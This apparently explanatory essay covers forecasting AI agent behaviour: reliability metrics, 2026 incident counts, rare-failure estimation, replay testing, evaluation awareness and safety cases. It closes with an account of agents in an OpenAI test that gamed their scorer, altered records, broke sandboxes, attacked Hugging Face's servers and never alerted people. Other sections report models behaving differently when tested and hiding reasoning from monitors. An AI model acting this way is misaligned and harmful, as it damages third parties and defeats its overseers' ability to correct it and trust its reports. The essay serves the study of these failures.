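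The measure also depends on accuracy, which may explain some of the results for model size. In the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers recorded which of a program's tests passed in each run. If an agent passes a particular test in a fraction a of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − a and its variance is a(1 − a), so its error incoherence is a. If an agent improves from passing a hard test in 5% of runs to passing it in 40%, its incoherence therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.40.

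On easy tests, incoherence can fall as agents improve. If an agent passes each of nine tests in 80% of runs and always fails a tenth, perhaps because that test is faulty, its incoherence over all ten is 0.51. A better agent that passes each of the nine in 98% of runs and also always fails the tenth has an incoherence of 0.15, because most of its remaining error comes from the tenth. Incoherence can therefore fall with capability on easy tasks and rise on hard ones, as it did for Qwen3, without any change in how the agent pursues its goals.

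### The objections and the reply

Critics emphasized this difference between the share of error and its amount. One described a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias a thousand times smaller. Its errors would be almost entirely incoherent, but it would hardly ever make one, and its score would not rule out that it could competently pursue a harmful goal. Critics also objected that the word "incoherence" suggests muddled thinking or a lack of stable goals, neither of which the study measured directly.

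Critics also objected to the claims about size. The abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but critics pointed out that size made no difference or reduced incoherence in many of the comparisons. For instance, Gemma 3's incoherence on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. They also objected to drawing conclusions about superintelligence from small models that failed to imitate an optimisation program. A small model that can't follow the program has a large bias because it lacks ability, which is very different from a capable system following the wrong goal.

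Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this criticism. They agreed that their choice of word had caused confusion, and revised both the paper and the blog post about it. In the revised post, they use the term "error incoherence" and say that it measures what errors look like rather than how often they occur. They also describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and call the finding about long tasks their most robust.

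Hägele and colleagues stood by their main argument. They replied that developers already work hard to reduce the total error, and that the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. A system that secretly pursued its own goal would fail in a consistent direction, which would show up as bias. If most of the error is variance instead, a model that departs from its intended goal will at least tend not to do so in the same way every time. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained into the system. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that developers do train into a system, which is why they think their results make research on reward hacking more important.

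This reply is reasonable for the tasks studied, where the intended answer was clear and the models had no obvious reason to behave differently under test. It is much weaker as a forecast about a system that recognises tests, since such a system could make only scattered errors while researchers were measuring it. The experiments also compared final answers and test results, not methods. Two agents that fixed a bug in completely different ways would count as identical if their programs passed the same tests, and an agent that reached the right result by a different forbidden route each time would be scored as making no errors.

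Scattered errors are harder to correct in an agent's actions than in answers to questions. One of the study's remedies is to average several answers to the same question, which leaves the bias unchanged but divides the variance by the number of answers. Averaging 32 of model B's answers would reduce its error from 0.20 to about 0.018 and its incoherence from 0.94 to 0.32. This works for questions because unused answers do no harm. It doesn't work for an action such as cancelling a stranger's gym booking, which takes effect as soon as the agent does it.

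### How consistently agents complete tasks

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to support their view that a highly capable system can still be unreliable. Their own study covers agents and includes much newer models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

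The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

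They used twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Five runs can't produce exactly half, so an agent whose true chance is 50% will score 0.2 on average.

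Outcome consistency and error incoherence both depend on the variance, p(1 − p), but they can rank agents in opposite orders. This is because outcome consistency measures the variance relative to its maximum, 0.25, while error incoherence measures it relative to the agent's error.

| Success rate on a task | Variance | Outcome consistency | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
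| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has far more consistent outcomes than one that succeeds 60% of the time, but its errors are more incoherent. Whether better models are less regular therefore depends on the measure. Outcome consistency is more useful to a user who wants to know whether the next run will succeed.

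Over the two years of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They suggest that the structured tasks of τ-bench make consistent behaviour easier, whereas agents on the open web can go wrong in more ways. Consistency was among the measures that improved least, but it didn't decline, so these results don't support the claim that agents have become less regular as they have improved.

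Comparing small and large models gives that claim more support. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. This explanation would fit the argument that new skills multiply the available methods, but their experiment didn't test it directly.

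Another explanation is low accuracy. A small model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. A larger model that solves the task in half of its runs scores 0, and scores rise again only as models succeed more often than that. The researchers recognise that consistent failure explains some of the high scores on hard tasks. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, rather than being lowest at the middle level, as the researchers had considered possible.

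The models' settings may also have affected the comparison. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, which reduces variation but doesn't remove it. For example, servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change how numbers are rounded and therefore which word the model chooses. The researchers left reasoning models on their default settings because those models don't let users turn off the randomness. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of the variation in their runs could come from this difference in settings.

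The study also compared the agents' actions, which makes it more relevant to forecasting methods. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another compares the order of the actions. Suppose one run consists of search, read, search, write, and another of search, search, read, write. The mix of actions is identical, so the first measure gives 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two changes, so the second measure gives 0.5. The agents scored substantially higher for the mix than for the order. So even when an agent repeats a task, the types of action it will use are easier to forecast than their sequence.

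The agents were mostly robust. They usually coped with failed tools and changed data formats, although the researchers tried only a limited range of faults. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where several models became much less accurate. The researchers suggest that on the open web, a slightly different reading of a request can lead to a completely different search. A forecaster who has tested one wording can't assume the same success rate for another.

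The predictability measures covered only how well an agent could judge its own success. After each task, it rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were generally better calibrated, although most agents remained far too confident on τ-bench. But an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings don't show which tasks it failed. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures hadn't noticeably improved on GAIA, and it had worsened in some of the most recent models. Even a perfect score would help only after the agent had acted.

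### The incident counts of 2026

Counts of real incidents, unlike laboratory studies, can't hold the task and the number of attempts constant. The best-known counts come from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. It collects public reports of AI systems deceiving users, ignoring instructions or getting round safeguards. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It explains that researchers need the project's real-world evidence as well as tests of scheming, because the tests may produce behaviour that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

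The centre's first report covered five months. According to its announcement, which SoylentNews reposted in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period. None was catastrophic. The centre noted that the rise coincided with the release of more capable and autonomous models.

It also checked whether the increase was simply due to people talking about AI more. Online discussion of scheming grew 1.7-fold over the same period, and negative discussion of AI in general grew 1.3-fold. Even if the growth in discussion of scheming raised reports of incidents by the same factor, a 2.9-fold rise would remain unexplained, so publicity probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

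Use is a different matter. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that somebody posts

and the comparison with online discussion bears only on the last of these. If the number of agent runs nearly tripled in those five months, it would explain the remaining rise without any change in behaviour. That is plausible, because new models and agent software attract new users. Incidents per run could also have risen because the runs became longer or because people approved fewer actions. The announcement gives no figures for any of this, so the count can't separate the effect of better models from the effects of using them more.

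The later figures are even harder to interpret. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the centre's 28 August release, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of* (2026) reported the July figure as a record and almost double June's. But if the total runs from January to July, the first five months had 1,200 incidents, an average of 240 a month. In that case, June was unusually quiet and July was only about 28% above the earlier average. OpenAI's agents also attacked another company in July, and news of this kind can make people more likely to notice and post about similar behaviour, though most of the publicity came later.

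The observatory's counts are also limited because it finds incidents through posts on the social network X, and software developers wrote most of the posts behind this year's cases (Eastern Eye, 2026). An agent's mistake enters the database only if somebody notices it, recognises that it matters and describes it in public. The observatory therefore believes that its figures are too low, and the total very likely is. This undercount would distort the trend only if the share of incidents that people post changed, which may well happen as agents spread from programmers to other users.

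The counts are good evidence that agents outside laboratories sometimes do things their users didn't want. To show that this is becoming more common per run, the observatory would need to know how many runs there were, how long they lasted and how closely people supervised them. AI companies hold much of this information. The News International reports that the observatory wants the companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, but incident reports without the number of runs would leave the rate unknown.

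## Forecasting behaviour before release

A developer knows exactly how many runs it has watched in testing, whereas public incident counts lack the total number of runs. But after release, users will soon make far more runs than any test can include. If an agent does something harmful in 1 run in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that it won't happen in 1,000 tests, yet it should happen about ten times in a million runs.

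A clean test record can only put an upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 tests, this chance falls below 5% once p is above about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. In general, the bound is about 3/n. A bound of 0.3% still allows 3,000 harmful runs in a million, and the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs to lower it to 1 in 100,000. The bound also holds only if the tests resemble what users will do, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that nobody can put a model in every possible environment.

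### Extrapolating from near misses

Researchers can learn more from the same number of tests by measuring how likely each one was to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour in question. This could be 1 in 10,000 even if every response seen so far was harmless. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many responses or, if the behaviour is producing a specific text, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

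The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this fraction often lies close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test set, and then extended the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds:

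ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

Converting this score back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The line then gives the last two rows of this table.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
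| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but could still forecast that some query among 100,000 will produce the behaviour about once every 60 times it is run.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among up to 90,000, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under many different instructions. When no instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer the likelier one, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for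 a simpler method. The models are now old, and choosing an answer is much simpler than acting. Estimating each elicitation probability for an agent would require many complete runs of the same task.

The line also has to stay straight beyond the data, and the small sample has to include the kinds of query that are riskiest in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that these assumptions can fail on ordinary data. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They also explain that a better formula may not help, because nobody can predict a model's scores on rare inputs from its scores on common ones if the common scores carry little information about the rare ones.

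One way to improve forecasts of a model's rare failures is to train the model so that these failures follow the same trend as its common ones. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training used a large collection of inputs that included rare kinds, so it presumably can't prepare a model for a kind of input that nobody has collected.

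Another method is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model so that it gives harmful responses more often, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response 1 time in 10,000 and the altered one 1 time in 5. About 100 of 500 responses from the altered model will be harmful. If the original model would have produced each of these 2,000 times less often, each counts as 1/2,000 of a response. Together they count as 0.05 responses out of 500, which is 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples.

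The method requires the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method with agents in mind, warns that if the altered model seldom produces some of the original's failures, the few that appear get enormous weights and can ruin the estimate. If none appear, the estimate is too low. Testing an agent altered to break rules in familiar ways may therefore reveal little about how often the original would break them in unfamiliar ways. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

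### Replaying real use

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next response. Another model graded these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the share of bad responses became the forecast. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

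The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older test of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%, which is little better than guessing.

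For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as replay. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better in 8 of those 11 categories, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories these will be.

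The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, including how tools worked. They estimated that without these differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

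Tools are an even greater problem with agents, because a run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on other systems or change them. A developer can't run an untested agent on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only access to some services. They then asked a third model to tell real endings from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids. With them, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

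A simulated reply can be convincing and still differ from the one the real system would give. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, as an agent with an unforeseen method does. A simulation of Andrew's gym booking would have been accurate only if the simulator had let customers cancel each other's places, as the real software did. If it had applied the usual permission check, it would have refused the cancellation, and the agent would have looked harmless or at least unsuccessful.

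Companies that use agents face the same problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests changes to its service agents before making them, using batches of 100 simulated customer conversations that each take under ten minutes to run. The simulations caught faulty tool calls, but they use an imitation of every tool that could change something, so they don't test side effects on the bank's real systems.

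OpenAI has since used simulation for much more capable agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps compare the two models, but the rate of a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still be as high as 1 in 18,000, and higher in work unlike those tasks. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

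### Asking the agent or another model

Asking an agent what it would do would be much cheaper than testing it. Early research gave some reason to think this could work. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), these models did better than other models trained to predict the same responses, and Binder and colleagues took this as a sign that a model has privileged access to information about itself.

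In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) set a harder test. They measured how often 12 models misbehaved, gave in to pressure or made mistakes under different conditions in nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict these rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
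|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general. Asking a model about itself rather than a generic agent mainly made its answers more flattering, lowering its predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points. The three largest models weren't noticeably better at predicting their own behaviour than the small ones. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. This improved some predictions but also changed the models'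 behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. A model can simulate its response to one prompt by going through much of the same process it would use to answer, but it has no obvious way to work out how often it would do something across many situations. An agent asked how it would handle an obstacle also doesn't know what its tools will return. On the agent tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, which Blandfort and Pawar suggest may explain some of the poor predictions.

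Agents also struggle with the simpler task of predicting whether they will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of tasks. The agents tended to be slightly better at telling successes from failures before starting a task than when reviewing it afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as a task went on.

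Even a crude separate predictor can forecast a model's behaviour better than the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 a record of a model's past behaviour and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the measured rates, compared with 0.19 when the model read its own record. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares a small agent's confidence at each step with a baseline that knows only how many steps the agent has taken. The score is the chance that a step from a successful attempt ranks above one from a failed attempt at the same task, so guessing would score 0.5. The agent's confidence scored 0.65 and the step count 0.75. The step count is predictive because failed and successful attempts differ in length.

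The agent's early confidence distinguished between tasks much better than between attempts at the same task. In the first three steps, it scored 0.83 at separating tasks the agent usually completed from tasks it usually failed. It scored only 0.61 at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, and 0.53 when measured at the first step. A forecaster can therefore get a fair idea of which tasks will go badly, but a much weaker idea of which attempts will.

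### Human forecasts and sudden abilities

Forecasters have often been surprised by what AI models could do. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score that models would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the best score was 50%. Experts have also failed to predict how models would behave. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. Such cases are well known because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often forecasts fail. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, for example, would have given quite good forecasts.

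Behaviour is hard to forecast partly because some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrasted this with the smooth improvement in a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Developers can forecast a larger model's loss quite accurately from smaller ones, but they couldn't have used that forecast to predict the size at which GPT-3 would learn to add. The versions with up to 6 billion parameters answered fewer than 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly, while the version with 13 billion answered 8% and the one with 175 billion answered 80%.

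Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from strict scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If the success rate at each step rises from 70% to 80% to 90% to 99%, the success rate for the whole task rises from 3% to 11% to 35% to 90%. A researcher who measured single steps would see steady progress. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) replied that some abilities still appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

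Smoother measures make the ability to complete a task easier to forecast, but the jump in completion rate still matters. Users care whether an agent finishes a ten-step task, and an agent that finishes 90% of the time can cause kinds of trouble that one with a 3% completion rate seldom gets far enough to cause.

### Behaviour that nobody has named

All of these methods require someone to define the behaviour and specify how to detect it. Jones and colleagues need a rule for identifying responses that show the behaviour. Importance sampling needs a way to make the behaviour more common, and a model can estimate how often it would do something only if the question describes it. If nobody has foreseen a behaviour, it has no description or detector, so nobody can calculate its rate, however many tests they run.

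Developers can partly avoid this by choosing a broad description. "Changes something that belongs to another customer" would cover Andrew's cancellation and many other methods without naming any of them, and a detector could look for the change itself. Lee and colleagues did this by counting a violation whenever a protected item had changed. But the description must refer to something the detector can observe, and somebody must already have realised that it matters.

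Williams and colleagues also had a model audit the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, without specifying them in advance. They report that this audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they checked. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI still recommends traditional targeted tests for rare but severe failures.

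OpenAI also gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in a new model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these searches found models that removed checks blocking their progress and invented records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find behaviour too rare to matter and miss behaviour outside the area searched.

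Some failures appear only in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, considers this inevitable and proposes finding them from the way users respond. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. These tests can catch the same failures if they recur, but OpenAI could write them only after seeing the failures in use.

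### When a model recognises the test

A forecast based on tests also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional test, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, and this similarity is one of the main advantages of replay.

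Later models are more aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that in 43% of the records from an automated audit, evidence from inside the model linked its belief that it was being tested to a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a rise in Chinese models too, from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

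The effect on behaviour is less clear, and cheema complains that Anthropic estimated neither its size nor its direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured it in a task that tempted the model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one unusual task. If the result holds elsewhere, a forecast based on an obvious test could underestimate the shortcut rate by a factor of about five.

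OpenAI found the opposite in a study of six models, which respected warnings less often in a safety test than in comparable real programming work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models' inferences about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded in 61% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 23% of runs where they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

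A forecaster therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every measured rate. Comparisons between models seem less affected, since OpenAI found that higher-scoring models in the test also tended to do better in real use. But when a test shows almost no misbehaviour, evaluation awareness makes the result hard to interpret. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, concluded that low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in its own risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

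### Limiting what an agent can bring about

A developer can try to limit the results an agent could produce by any method, instead of forecasting which methods it will use. An agent with a payment card limited to $50 can't spend more than $50 on that card, whatever it buys. If the gym's software had accepted changes only to Andrew's own bookings, nobody would have needed to think of all the ways an agent might get him ahead of a stranger.

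A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the system isn't capable of causing the harm, that safeguards would stop it even if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first two arguments can work without a prediction of the agent's methods. The third depends much more on the forecasts discussed above.

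A developer who argues that an agent is safe because of its safeguards has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable and show that every route by which the agent could cause them passes through a safeguard. The developer also has to show that the safeguards would hold against an agent trying to get past them. A low measured rate of misbehaviour is a different kind of evidence, because a test in which the agent never attempts a forbidden change provides little evidence of whether the system would have blocked one. Testers therefore have to attempt the change themselves or instruct an agent to do it.

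An inventive agent is most likely to break the assumption that the developer knows all the routes. The simulated island's designers wrote all its rules but did not foresee the mid-jump throw. An agent barred from changing other people's bookings might email the gym's staff and persuade them to do it, though the safety case never mentioned the staff. Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. For example, an agent limited to $50 per purchase could still overspend by making many purchases.

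Another doubtful assumption is that safeguards fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 harmful action in 100. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same action only 1 time in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw disables all of them, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that searches for a way past the safeguards makes this worse, because it can keep trying until it finds the shared flaw. The case should therefore include a limit on the number of attempts, or an alarm that stops the agent after the first few.

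Safeguards that rely on reading the agent's reasoning need special care. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims to complement OpenAI's safety cases: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The second and third claims face the sampling problem and may also be affected by evaluation awareness. The fourth is getting harder to support. OpenAI's report on Astra says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

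The argument in a safety case also has to remain true after release. An agent that keeps notes may learn a new technique, and its users may connect it to tools that the developer never considered. The developer should specify which tools, permissions and memory the safety case covers, so that a change to any of them prompts a new assessment.

Limits on what an agent can do stop some legitimate work, even when they work as intended. Blocked agents take forbidden shortcuts more often, so a developer who adds limits should expect more attempts to get round them, and should give the agent a permitted way to report that it is stuck.

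## What agents did in real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test in which many tasks had no legitimate solution and the agents had no safe way to give up. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By early October, three smaller incidents had followed, one each at a British government institute, at OpenAI and on the cloud of the Chinese company Tencent.

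### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model will need, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this kind of work. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems. OpenAI expected the agents to work alone and without internet access.

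*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

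The tasks themselves were the obstacle. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever found the right answer to any of 198 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it.

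On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, and it found a way to leave a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted the flag and passed, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make a cheated answer look legitimate. They tried to make the tasks easier, interfere with the scorer and change their own records.

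The attack grew out of this work. Agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs of the test, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found users' login credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next day it found a way to obtain data from the company's servers. Other agents then stopped their other work to join the attack, and participation among those active on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

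Most of the coordinating agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems. This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

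Some agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity clearly unethical. Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one of them objected. But messages from other agents could also lead an agent to act despite its doubts. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its instructions covered only the test program. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

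Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one.

### What Cotra had expected

Before the investigation, Cotra knew from OpenAI's first statement that more than one model had taken part. She later listed five things she had still got very wrong.

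Hundreds of unconnected runs worked together, which she hadn't expected. She had assumed that a few agents broke out of their sandboxes separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. The agents had also set up several message boards, one of which was five hours older than the main board but attracted fewer users. She had seen reports that agents were "leaving notes" for one another, but thought this might be a garbled description of something more ordinary, such as the summaries agents write of their own earlier work.

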